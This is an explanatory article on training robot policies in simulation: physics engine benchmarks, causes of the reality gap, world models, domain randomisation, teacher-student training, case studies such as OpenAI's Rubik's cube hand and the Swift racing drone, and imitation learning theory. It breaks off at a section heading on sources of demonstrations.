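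Newton, founded by Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Disney Research, lets users choose among several solvers, including MuJoCo Warp. Nvidia's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes an option called hydroelastic contact, which spreads pressure over a patch of surface instead of concentrating it at a few points. This captures a fingertip's resistance to twisting. Users have to turn it on because MuJoCo Warp uses MuJoCo's own collision detection by default, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page.

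*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, measured the speed of four of these engines on the same consumer graphics card. It counted physics steps per second, summed over all the copies of a scene running at once, with no learning or image rendering. The two scenes were a robot arm following random commands and a stack of 27 cubes falling to the ground.

| Engine | Contact method | Arm, steps per second | Cubes, steps per second |
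|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | Its own constraint solver | 11.1 million | 22,000 |
| MuJoCo Warp | MuJoCo's soft contacts | 3.5 million | 166,000 |
| MJX | MuJoCo's soft contacts | 1.9 million | 5,300 |
| Isaac Lab | PhysX, with polygonal friction limits | 1.9 million | 472,000 |
| Newton | Depends on the solver | Not tested | Not tested |

Zhang and colleagues found that Genesis simulated a freely moving arm six times as fast as Isaac Lab, but was 21 times slower with a collapsing stack of cubes. The arm touches little, while the stack has dozens of contacts, so speed measured on one task does little to predict speed on another. They ran each engine with as many copies of the scene as it could handle, so the number of copies also varied.

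Makers' speed figures are harder to use. NVIDIA claims that MuJoCo Warp is 252 times as fast as MJX for walking and 475 times as fast for handling objects, but gives no steps per second. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), who develop a training framework but neither engine, compared the two on the Unitree G1 humanoid. With 8,192 copies of a robot whose limbs could all collide with each other, MuJoCo Warp was 50 times as fast. It was 5.5 times as fast when only the feet could touch the floor, and 3.3 times as fast on another task with five possible contacts.

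At every step, MJX examined all 502 pairs of parts that might touch, while MuJoCo Warp discarded distant pairs first. In the full-collision test, MJX ran 7,574 robot steps per second, fewer than the 8,296 that ordinary MuJoCo reached with eight processes on a desktop processor. NVIDIA used different tasks and a more powerful graphics card, so these results don't disprove its claims, but they show that the choice of task can produce a very large speedup factor.

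MuJoCo Warp completed about 378,000 robot steps per second in the same test. Each robot step consisted of four physics steps of 5 milliseconds. At that rate, simulating the 147 million steps needed to train ANYmal would take about six and a half minutes. Nvidia's figures for Isaac Lab aren't comparable, because *Isaac Lab* (2025) divides the number of steps by the combined time for simulation and learning.

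Zhang and colleagues also compared the engines with a real collision. They rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide, and recorded where the cubes lay after 5 seconds. They did this 16 times, entered the measured friction and weights into each engine, and matched the simulated positions to the real ones. The average mismatch was 4.0 centimetres for MJX, 4.2 for MuJoCo Warp, 4.8 for Genesis and 5.4 for Isaac Lab. ManiSkill had the smallest mismatch, 2.5 centimetres, although it uses the same engine as Isaac Lab, PhysX, so accuracy doesn't depend on the engine alone. The test covered a single scene with approximate friction values, and a collapsing stack magnifies tiny errors.

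Some engines also gave different results for identical copies of the same scene. In MuJoCo Warp, the cubes ended 4.6 centimetres apart on average between copies, though the researchers had switched off all deliberate randomness. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and collisions amplify the difference. MJX and Genesis gave the same result every time. Newton's developers have also worked on the problem. Version 1.5.0 generates hydroelastic contacts deterministically, according to humanoid.guide's *Newton v1.5.0 adds vectorized joint control for robot simulation*.

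### Where the reality gap comes from

The *reality gap* is the difference between simulator and world that makes a policy perform worse on hardware. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the loss that a particular policy suffers, which they write as

|J(simulator) − J(world)|,

where J is the expected total reward. A robust policy can lose little even when the simulator is quite wrong, so engineers don't need a perfect one. They do need to know which errors matter for their task.

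Most simulators assume that a motor delivers torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command, which causes errors in fast movement. A real motor lags, its gears have slack, and the manufacturer's software may filter or limit the command without the engineer's knowledge. Battery voltage also drops under heavy load, which reduces the available torque just when a robot pushes off to jump. Errors also occur in very slow movement, because small commands can fall within a motor's dead zone and have no effect. A policy that has to make fine adjustments near standstill may jitter as a result.

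Signals take time to travel between a robot's sensors, computer and motors, and some get lost. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 centimetres during a 20-millisecond delay, which matters little for waving but is enough to miss a ball or knock over a glass. A policy trained without delays corrects an error that has already changed, so the robot can overcorrect and start to oscillate.

Errors in simulated friction and contact do the most harm in grasping and assembly. Real friction varies with speed, and real materials deform under pressure, but physics engines usually assume a fixed friction coefficient and a few contact points. A policy may therefore learn a grip that holds in the simulator but slips in reality. Even a good contact model needs accurate values for friction, mass and stiffness, which are hard to measure and change with wear.

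Errors in simulated sensor data harm tasks that depend on finding things. Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion that movement causes in real images. Real depth cameras return no reading at the edges of some objects, but many simulators only add random noise of constant size. A robot locating a transparent cup or navigating a cluttered room may therefore receive images unlike any it trained on.

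The assumption that bodies are rigid doesn't hold for soft materials such as cloth, cables and food, which change shape as the robot handles them. Simulating tasks like folding a shirt or plugging in a hose therefore needs a different, slower kind of calculation. *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (2025) reports that Isaac Sim, the program underneath Isaac Lab, took 26.6 milliseconds per step for a cloth made of 40,000 points, or about 38 steps per second. The paper presents a competing simulator, but describes Isaac Sim as the strongest of the three existing programs tested.

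### Why walking suffers less

A walking robot makes and breaks a few contacts with ground that is far heavier than it is, while a hand keeps many contacts at once, most of them close to slipping, on an object much lighter than itself. Abuelsamen points out that the number of contacts and the difference in mass both make the contact equations harder to solve. With many redundant contacts, some solvers add jamming forces that don't exist, which can make a poor grasp look secure. When heavy and light bodies are stacked together, the same solvers may not reach an answer.

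*Contact Models in Robotics* found that on flat ground, the choice of contact model and solver hardly affected how well a simulated quadruped kept to its commanded speed. The engines' results diverged only on rough, slippery terrain. A walking robot can also often recover from a slip with its next step, whereas dropping a cup usually ends the attempt. Whole-body movement can transfer well from simulation even on two legs. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained a policy in MuJoCo Warp while varying the simulated physics, and a humanoid AgiBot X2 Ultra then used it to perform a continuous 43-second movement.

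Robot hands also fail for reasons other than badly simulated contact. Abuelsamen found that most papers name a cause without isolating it. DeXtreme, a well-known project, listed four possible reasons why its robot hand did worse in reality than in simulation, including a thumb that was faulty in most of the trials, but tested none of them separately. When researchers did isolate a cause, it was usually sensing or motors. The clearest evidence that physics errors matter comes from an experiment in which researchers fitted several simulators to a real robot, with varying accuracy. The policy from the most accurate simulator grasped the object in 8 of 10 attempts, and the policy from the least accurate one in none.

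### World models: learning the simulator from data

A *world model*, the kind of network that XSoma uses to predict a robot's movements, can also learn from video and take the place of a physics simulator. This helps with cloth, which is hard to describe in equations but easy to film. The network trains on recordings of observations and the actions that followed. At each moment, it predicts the next observation, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and the recording. Nobody has to supply a friction coefficient, because the recordings already include the effects of friction.

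The best-known algorithms that train policies in this way belong to the Dreamer series, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019. Predicting every pixel of every image would be slow, so Dreamer compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Its world model learns to predict the next list from the current list and the action, and to predict the reward. To train the policy, Dreamer starts from a recorded situation. The policy chooses an action and the model predicts the result. This repeats for about 15 steps, and then a critic estimates the reward still to come. The policy improves by training on these imagined rollouts. The robot then tries out the improved policy, and the new recordings are added to the model's training data.

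In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues ran this process on physical robots with no simulator. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour. After another 10 minutes of training, it could withstand pushes or get back up quickly. The policy learned more from each minute of real movement because it could practise many imagined variations of it.

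### Errors that feed on themselves

A world model is accurate only near its data, and its errors grow as it predicts from its own predictions. Suppose each prediction adds an error ε and multiplies the error already present by a factor L. After H steps the total is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

If each step adds an error ε of 1 millimetre and multiplies the existing error by L = 1.1, the predicted position of a cup is off by 32 millimetres after 15 steps, which might still be accurate enough for a robot to learn from. After 50 steps the error exceeds a metre. Contact tends to increase L, because a small difference in where a finger lands can determine whether the cup stays upright or falls.

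Physics simulators accumulate errors too, but their equations prevent a cup from vanishing or doubling in size. A world model has no such guarantee unless its designers build one in. Training can also lead the policy towards situations where the model wrongly predicts a high reward, just as policies exploit faulty physics in a simulator.

The usual remedy is to keep imagined rollouts short, as XSoma does, and restart them from recorded states. SuperMimic, a related method in Al-Hafez and colleagues' framework, replaces only the physics with a learned model and keeps the ordinary formulas for reward and for when an attempt ends. Errors in the learned physics can still mislead the policy, but the network does not predict the reward directly.

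### Results on real robots

Larger models learn first from video that contains no robot actions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained *V-JEPA 2* (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings that included the arm's movements. They used it to control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. The system received a picture of the desired result, predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, and carried out the one whose predicted outcome best matched the picture. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, so the method suits objects that stay still while the robot computes.

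A policy that trains inside the model beforehand avoids this wait. *Ctrl-World* (2025), by Guo, Shi and colleagues, is a video model trained on about 95,000 recorded robot attempts. It can produce consistent video for more than 20 seconds, far longer than Dreamer's 15 steps. The researchers ran an existing policy inside it, kept only the imagined attempts that passed a check for success, and trained the policy further on them. The policy's success rate on the real robot rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. Other researchers use such models to score policies without running a robot.

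A *world-action model* is a single network that predicts both the coming video frames and the actions that would produce them. The robot then carries out those actions. The designers hope that learning how scenes change will help the robot make movements that its own recordings don't contain. Video of people can also be used for training, because learning to predict frames requires no record of motor commands.

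DreamZero (2026) is a world-action model with 14 billion parameters. In tests by Nvidia, which made it, real robots did more than twice as well with DreamZero on new tasks and in new surroundings as they did with leading vision-language-action models. The latter start as models of images and text and learn to output actions through further training on robot data. Because generating video is slow, DreamZero updates its plan only 7 times a second, even after considerable optimisation, while ANYmal's much smaller walking policy chose a new action 50 times a second.

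## Moving a policy from simulation to a physical robot

A policy trained in simulation adapts to the simulator's errors as well as its physics. Engineers can make the simulator match the robot more closely, or train the policy to tolerate the remaining differences. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both, then testing on the robot, adjusting the simulator and training again.

### Measuring the robot to correct the simulator

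*System identification* means finding the simulator settings that reproduce what the real machine does. Suppose a simulated block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 starts sliding at 1 metre per second and stops after 12.7 centimetres, while the real block stops after 10. The stopping distance is v²/(2μg), so the real coefficient must be about 0.51, and the engineer enters that value in the simulator.

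A robot has dozens of such parameters, and they affect one another, so engineers fit them together. They record the real robot carrying out a series of commands, replay the same commands in the simulator with settings ξ, and search for the settings that minimise

E(ξ) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(simulator, ξ) − sₜ(robot)‖²,

the average squared gap between simulated and real states over T time steps. The recorded movement has to depend on the parameter in question. The sliding block would stop after 10 centimetres whatever it weighed, so this experiment gives no information about its mass.

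Sometimes no setting fits. A rigid-body simulator has no parameter for the bending of a flexible arm, for instance. Engineers can then train a *residual model*, which learns the error that remains and adds it to the simulator's prediction:

next state = simulator(s, a) + correction(s, a).

Both techniques need recordings from the actual robot, sometimes with external cameras to track its true position. The fit also goes out of date as parts wear.

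### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* avoids the search for the true settings by training the policy on many possible ones. Each simulated robot gets its own values for such things as friction, mass, motor delay and sensor noise, drawn at random from chosen ranges. If the policy uses a camera, the program also varies lighting, surface textures and the camera's position. Training then looks for the policy parameters θ that achieve

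max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ),

where J(θ, ξ) is the expected total reward in a simulator with settings ξ, and p(ξ) describes how often each setting occurs. A trick that works at only one friction value adds little to this average. If the real robot behaves like some simulator within the ranges, the policy should be able to control it.

Engineers using this method often have to run the robot repeatedly to choose the ranges, although in principle they need only a rough idea of what is plausible and a robot for the final test. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that their previous project took a great deal of this manual tuning.

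Randomisation also changes only the numbers in the simulator's equations. If the simulator models a towel as a rigid sheet, no choice of friction or weight will make the towel fold.

### Why too much randomisation makes a policy timid

Wide ranges can reduce performance, even though they seem safer than narrow ones. For example, friction can keep a robot on its path round a bend of radius r = 1 metre up to a speed of √(μgr), which is 2.8 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient μ of 0.8. The robot cannot sense how slippery the floor is. Its reward is its speed in metres per second for a clean turn and −10 for a fall.

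If training covers floors from μ = 0.7 to 0.9, the best average score comes from running at 2.6 metres per second, the fastest safe speed on the slipperiest floor. If training covers μ = 0.1 to 1.0, the best speed drops to about 1 metre per second. The policy will then cross the real floor at roughly a third of the speed that floor allows, because it has to use one speed on every floor, including ice. Lighter penalties for falling would make the policy run faster but fall more often.

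A policy with memory can avoid this compromise. It can start carefully, use its sensors to detect how much its feet slip, and speed up if the grip is good. Training such a policy across many simulators teaches it how to adjust as well as how to move.

### Learning from a teacher that sees hidden state

A simulator holds exact values for things a real robot can't measure, such as the friction under each foot or the position of an object behind its hand. *Teacher-student training* uses this information in three steps.

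1. Engineers train a teacher policy in simulation and give it the hidden values. The teacher learns faster because it doesn't have to infer them.
2. They train a student policy that receives only what the real robot's sensors will provide, often with a short history. In a common version, the student controls the simulated robot and learns to match the action that the teacher would have taken in each state it reaches.
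3. They install the student on the robot and leave the teacher behind.

The history matters because hidden conditions, such as a slippery floor, affect the joint readings. A related method, *rapid motor adaptation*, trains a separate network to estimate a compact description of these conditions, which the policy takes as input. Neither method needs real-world data, but the simulated sensors have to resemble the real ones.

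The student can fail when the teacher's choice depends on something the student can't infer. Suppose a teacher steers 30 degrees left or right around a post, depending on which side is clear, and the student can't see which side is clear. A student trained to minimise squared error will learn the average of the two, which is straight ahead into the post. One remedy, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe in work on humanoid walking, is to train the student on the task reward as well as the teacher's actions.

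### Rebuilding a real scene in simulation

*Real-to-sim reconstruction* builds a simulated copy of the place where the robot will work. Engineers photograph or film a place such as a kitchen from several angles, and software reconstructs the shapes in three dimensions. The engineers then add what the pictures don't show directly: which parts move and on which hinges, how heavy the objects are, and how much friction there is between them. A learned renderer produces realistic camera images from any viewpoint, and the policy trains in the finished copy.

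This method needs recordings of the particular scene. Shapes and appearance are easier to infer from them than hinges and sliding parts. Aljalbout and colleagues report that methods for inferring these moving parts from video still fall well short of reality, and that the problem is hardest when nobody opens the door or drawer during the recording. They also describe a system that used the whole process to train a policy for a physical robot. It trained a first policy on real data, used that policy to train a teacher policy in simulation, and then trained a student policy that worked from camera images.

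### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

Akkaya and colleagues used three of these ideas to make a five-fingered robot hand solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program computed which faces to turn. The policy had to make the turns, without dropping the cube, by either rotating the top face or rolling the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

The team first sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands. The joints moved visibly differently, partly because the two outer joints of each real finger share a tendon. The team added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers and fitted the settings to the recorded movements, which improved performance significantly. They also built a simulated cube from 26 rigid pieces. The pieces jammed when their edges were perfectly sharp, so the team bevelled the edges by 1.4 millimetres.

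The researchers then applied *automatic domain randomisation*. Training began with a single simulator, set to the measured values. From time to time, the program fixed one parameter at the edge of its current range, drew the others at random and counted the policy's successes. After enough of these runs, it widened the range at that edge if the average was high and narrowed it if the average was low. The policy had a memory, and the researchers found clear signs that it adjusted to the current simulator during an attempt. During training, the critic received exact simulator values, while the policy received noisy ones.

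Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience. OpenAI reported that the hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of the hardest, which needed 26. If each rotation succeeded independently, the success rate per rotation would be 94% to 97%, so the low totals come largely from the length of the task. The hand also worked inside a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips, and some experiments used a cube with built-in sensors.

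Later systems trained in simulation can deal with a wider variety of objects and places than the project's system could, but the two described below use simple grippers and don't turn objects within the hand.

### ANYmal and walking over rough ground

Research on the four-legged robot ANYmal established two of the methods for walking. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the idealised motors in their simulator with a neural network trained on measurements from real joints. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee et al., 2020), one of ten key papers in Rifaki's *Sim-to-Real Transfer Reading List* (2026), used a teacher policy and a student policy. The teacher received exact information about the terrain and the robot's contacts with it, while the student had only a history of the robot's own movement and had to walk over natural ground without seeing it.

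Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal in 20 minutes, faster than this early work. Seo and colleagues later reached similar times for humanoids, which are harder to balance.

### Swift, the racing drone

In a 2019 competition for autonomous racing drones, the two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the course. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with the opponent and two by flying more slowly.

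One neural network in Swift finds the corners of the gates in the camera image, and conventional software combines these corners with motion-sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and speed. The policy is a much smaller network, with two layers of 128 units, and outputs the total thrust and three rates of rotation. Training it with PPO on 100 simulated drones for 100 million steps took 50 minutes.

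The team then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds in total while a motion-capture system recorded its true path. They used this data to build two residual models, one for the drone's errors in estimating its own position and one for accelerations that the simulator did not predict. They added both to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps, without randomising the drone's physics.

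Kaufmann and colleagues also compared this approach with domain randomisation, in simulated tests with realistic sensing errors or aerodynamics. The policy trained with randomisation never completed a lap, while Swift's policy succeeded in every setting. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had used real flight data. When they gave the competing methods the same data on sensing errors, they all improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

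This accuracy applied to one drone on one track. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots could hit a gate at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked. Swift also reacted faster than the pilots, with a delay of 40 milliseconds compared with their average of 220. Krinner and colleagues later trained a vision-based racing policy with a world model that used hidden simulator state. Aljalbout and colleagues credit this work with more efficient training, which does not necessarily mean winning more races.

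### Walking and soccer in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding AI* reports that basically every company building humanoid robots now teaches them to walk in simulation. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical process. Thousands of simulated robots, each with different physical parameters, walked over varied terrain while being tripped and pushed. The policy was rewarded for matching recorded human walking, following a commanded speed, saving power and resisting disturbances.

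On Figure's physical robots, a conventional controller measures the torque at the joints and corrects it thousands of times a second, which compensates for errors in how the simulation models the motors. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual adjustment. This is the company's own account and gives no failure rates, so it is evidence that the policy transfers, but not that it transfers reliably.

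Skild makes control software for many kinds of robot. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026), its S1 model played more than 140 years of simulated soccer against recent versions of itself, and a Unitree G1 humanoid then played against people and other robots in the real world. The only objective during self-play was to score goals, and Skild says that tackling, shielding the ball and dribbling past defenders developed without separate rewards.

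Before self-play, S1 practised dribbling and kicking in drills that each had a reward and a human movement to copy. Skild has not yet published how it transferred the policy to hardware. By 2024, Google DeepMind had already trained policies in simulation that let miniature humanoid robots play one-on-one soccer in the real world, so the new part of Skild's claim is mainly the use of larger robots and a general model.

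### Picking up objects after training only in simulation

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested whether the same approach could work for handling objects. Scripted planning programs, which knew where every object was, carried out 1.7 million tasks in 94,200 simulated indoor environments, producing 5,704 hours of robot activity. The simulations varied in lighting, textures, friction, mass and camera positions. Each hour of data cost $2 to $5 in computing time. A vision-language-action model called MolmoBot then learned by imitating the programs' movements from camera images, not by trial and error.

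MolmoBot then controlled a real arm without any training on real robot data. In four rooms, it had to move objects such as a banana or a mug onto or into another object. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a leading model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data.

*MolmoB0T* attributes the advantage to the data, but the model also mattered. An older design, π0, trained on the paper's simulated data, succeeded in 46.5% of trials, only slightly more than π0.5 and far fewer than MolmoBot with the same source of data. MolmoBot did less well at opening doors. A version specialised for the task succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation, but in only two of nine real trials, some of which had hardware faults.

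In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a Unitree G1 humanoid the task of walking to a bowl, grasping it and lifting it. A scripted teacher with access to hidden simulator state produced 150,000 demonstrations in about as many scenes, totaling about 650 hours. A previously trained controller handled balance and steps, so the new policy only had to choose the walking direction, body height and arm movements.

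The student's success rate in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, and was still 67% with 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to the teacher's hidden state. The teacher switched from walking to reaching according to an internal counter, which the student couldn't see and had to guess from images of a single moment. The student often reached for the bowl while it was still too far away.

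Further reinforcement learning in simulation raised the success rate there to 83%. On the real robot, the rate rose from 56.7% (17 of 30 trials) to 73.3% (22 of 30). A difference of five trials could easily be due to chance, so the simulated result is the stronger evidence that the extra training helped.

Success in simulation can be a poor predictor of success on a real robot, as two variants of the student showed. One used a different image-processing network, and the other predicted absolute joint positions instead of changes in position. They completed the full task in 42% and 45% of simulated attempts, but each failed all ten attempts on the real robot. The team also trained a version for many kinds of object, which reached 62% in simulation. On the robot, it fetched several kinds but was noticeably less robust, and the team published no success rate.

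### Can simulation teach robots to handle anything?

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Ai2 project, told Understanding AI that his group was betting on "large amounts of diversity in simulation" to overcome the reality gap. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, argued that a model trained to adapt to enough simulated environments and robot bodies will also adapt to the real world. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed did not share this optimism.

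The sceptics mainly object that simulators reproduce some physical effects too poorly for variety to help. They usually cite friction, because a small error in it can decide whether a grip holds. Krishna's team accepts part of this objection. It chose rigid and hinged objects because current simulators handle them well enough, and left cloth, rope, food and tight insertion, such as fitting a peg into a hole, as open problems.

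The Ai2 and FetchMan results count against the strongest sceptical view, that a policy for handling objects always needs some real robot data. The two projects aren't fully independent, since they shared some researchers and a library of simulated scenes. They also tested fairly forgiving tasks. A gripper can hold a bowl by its rim even if the simulated friction is somewhat wrong. Rayyan and colleagues note that MolmoBot picked up every bowl in its own simulated data but only 66.8% of objects overall.

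Ai2's experiments on its own data also qualify Krishna's argument. With the number of demonstrations held at 50,000, adding more simulated environments had little effect on success at picking up objects. Adding more classes of object improved the results in simulation, but the benefit on the real robot soon levelled off. Adding more demonstrations did help. The researchers suggest that variety in shapes and movements matters more than variety in rooms, and that MolmoBot may already have learned from ordinary images to cope with different surroundings. Each real-world result came from only 30 trials in one room, so the tests could have missed small benefits.

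Policies trained in simulation can handle some tasks with difficult contact. OpenAI's robot hand turned a cube whose pieces rub and jam, and Aljalbout and colleagues list assembly among the tasks that such policies have performed on real robots. But OpenAI measured and modelled its hand in detail before it randomised anything, and Swift relied on real flight data where randomisation failed. Both cases suggest that where small physical errors matter, some measurement of the real machine helps more than additional variety in the simulation.

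Skild's soccer result has little bearing on the dispute, because kicking a ball doesn't require a stable grip. Pathak hinted in August 2026 that future releases would support his view, and later that month Skild showed S1 learning new manipulation tasks from a video of a person. That demonstrates fast learning, but it doesn't establish that the skill came from simulation alone. A more direct test would be to train a policy only in simulation, have it fold real cloth or fit real connectors, and publish its success rates.

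Researchers disagree less in practice than their public positions suggest. *MolmoB0T* proposes using simulation for interactions that are easy to simulate, so that people can spend their time recording the rest on real robots. It also concedes that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work. Aljalbout and colleagues cite several studies in which training on both simulated and real data improved policies that work from camera images.

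## Learning from demonstrations, and how much robot data exists

MolmoBot and FetchMan both learned by copying scripted programs that had access to the position of every object. For a task that nobody can script or simulate well, such as folding a cardboard box, a robot can copy a person instead. *Imitation learning* is supervised training of a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a robot doing the task. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, each recorded observation is an input and the action that followed is its label. The engineer doesn't need a reward function, and the robot doesn't have to find its first success by trial and error.

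The closed loop still causes problems when a robot learns from demonstrations. In the late 1980s, a neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a van by copying a human driver. The driver stayed near the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back after drifting away.

### How one mistake leads to others

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard analysis. Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator visited, and the task lasts T steps. The chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. In the worst case, that mistake takes the robot somewhere the demonstrations never went, and it gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

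Tε × T = T²ε.

If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be Tε. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, Tε is 1, while the T²ε bound is 100, which is uninformative because a 100-step task can't contain more than 100 mistakes. A policy that got every step wrong after its first error would average about 37 mistakes, because the first error often comes late or not at all. The squared growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. With ε = 0.0001, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises that policy's average from about 0.5 mistakes to about 2.

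### Correcting the policy in the states it reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy controls the robot and reaches its own states, including some that it enters by mistake.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those states.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

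After enough rounds, the extra cost compared with the expert is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policies visit and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back within a few steps, so u is small and the total grows only in proportion to T. If a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears. The comparison of 100 with 1 also assumes that ε is the same in both cases, but the states a learned policy visits may be harder than those the expert visits.

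People find it awkward to name the right motor command without holding the controls, so robot teams usually let them take over from the robot instead. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with a two-armed robot that had to fold a cardboard box and close its lid. The general policy never succeeded. Another 10 hours of demonstrations, recorded under strict rules to make all the operators work the same way, brought its performance to only 24%. The policy seemed to have learned the overall task but couldn't make the small adjustments along the way.

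The team then let the policy run, and an operator took control whenever it struggled. Each round produced 1 to 1.5 hours of data. Operators controlled the robot for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second. Allshire and colleagues call these corrections crucial to the final performance. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because the team had recorded the original demonstrations inside a cage and the corrections without one. The policy could use the visible cage as a cue for how to act. The team therefore mixed 80% earlier data with 10% corrections and 10% from the rest of the new attempts.

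### Theory that narrows the difference

The T² bound describes the worst problem and one way of measuring error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with *logarithmic loss*, which adds up −log π(a | s) for every action in a demonstration. This sum measures how probable the policy makes the demonstration as a whole, whereas the older analysis counted disagreements step by step. The learned policy's shortfall in reward is then at most of the order of

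R log|Π| / n, where the older bound was RT log|Π| / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the largest possible total reward. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T, so the old bound grows as T² and the new one as T. For a task of 100 steps, the new bound gives the same guarantee with a hundredth of the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions DAgger can't do better without further assumptions about the policies. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall once they scaled the rewards to the same total.

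The result assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Human operators vary their actions, and with such experts the T² growth can return.

A policy that chooses among five buttons can match an expert exactly, but a robot's joint commands are almost always slightly off, and the physics may enlarge the error at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem well behaved. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from stored recordings can avoid this. In stable systems, plain behaviour cloning can avoid it if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path. The case for corrections is therefore strong in delicate physical tasks and weaker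 where the robot's mechanics damp small errors.

### How a VLA produces actions

Google researchers built the first vision-language-action model (VLA), RT-2, in 2023 by training an existing vision and language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. According to Understanding Robots, the largest version had 55 billion parameters and could issue only one to three commands a second. Later VLAs are smaller and produce a *chunk*, a short sequence of actions, each time they run. Physical Intelligence's π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

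The VLA that Allshire and colleagues built works as follows.

1. It receives three small camera images (one from above and one from each gripper), a written instruction such as "load the plates into the dish rack", and 14 numbers that describe the robot's joints.
2. Gemma 3, a vision and language model with 4 billion parameters, processes this input. A further layer condenses the result into eight lists of 512 numbers.
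3. A much smaller network, the *action head*, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten passes into 30 successive sets of target joint positions, guided by those lists.
4. The robot carries out 30 sets a second, so the chunk lasts one second.

The program computes the next chunk of actions while the robot is still moving. The new chunk begins with the actions already under way, so that the robot doesn't switch from one way of doing the task to another partway through.

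To train the action head, the program blends a demonstrated chunk with random noise,

x = (1 − τ) · noise + τ · chunk,

where τ lies between 0 and 1. The head sees x and learns to predict chunk − noise, the direction that leads to the demonstrated action. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts. Different noise can lead to different valid movements. If some demonstrators went left around a post and others went right, the policy can pick one side instead of averaging the two.

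A policy's design matters as much as its training data. Allshire and colleagues connected the same language model to the same action head in three different ways and trained each version on the same recordings. The three versions averaged 61%, 33% and 12% progress across three real tasks. A policy with only a small text encoder in place of the large language model completed the tasks about as often as the best vision-language-action model (VLA), although the VLA did better with larger training batches.

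A robot executing a chunk of actions doesn't react to new images for part of a second, yet chunking usually improves behaviour cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the benefit to stability, the tendency of some systems to damp small deviations by themselves. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) instead attributes most of it to the use of older images, because later actions in a chunk depend on an image from a moment ago, when the robot had drifted less from familiar states.

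Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to an action, then either let the rest of the chunk run or had the policy plan again. Neither consistently reduced the error. This is one independent researcher's result, but it agrees with the box-folding experiment that a new image of a mistake doesn't help a policy that has never learned to correct one.

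### Five sources of demonstrations

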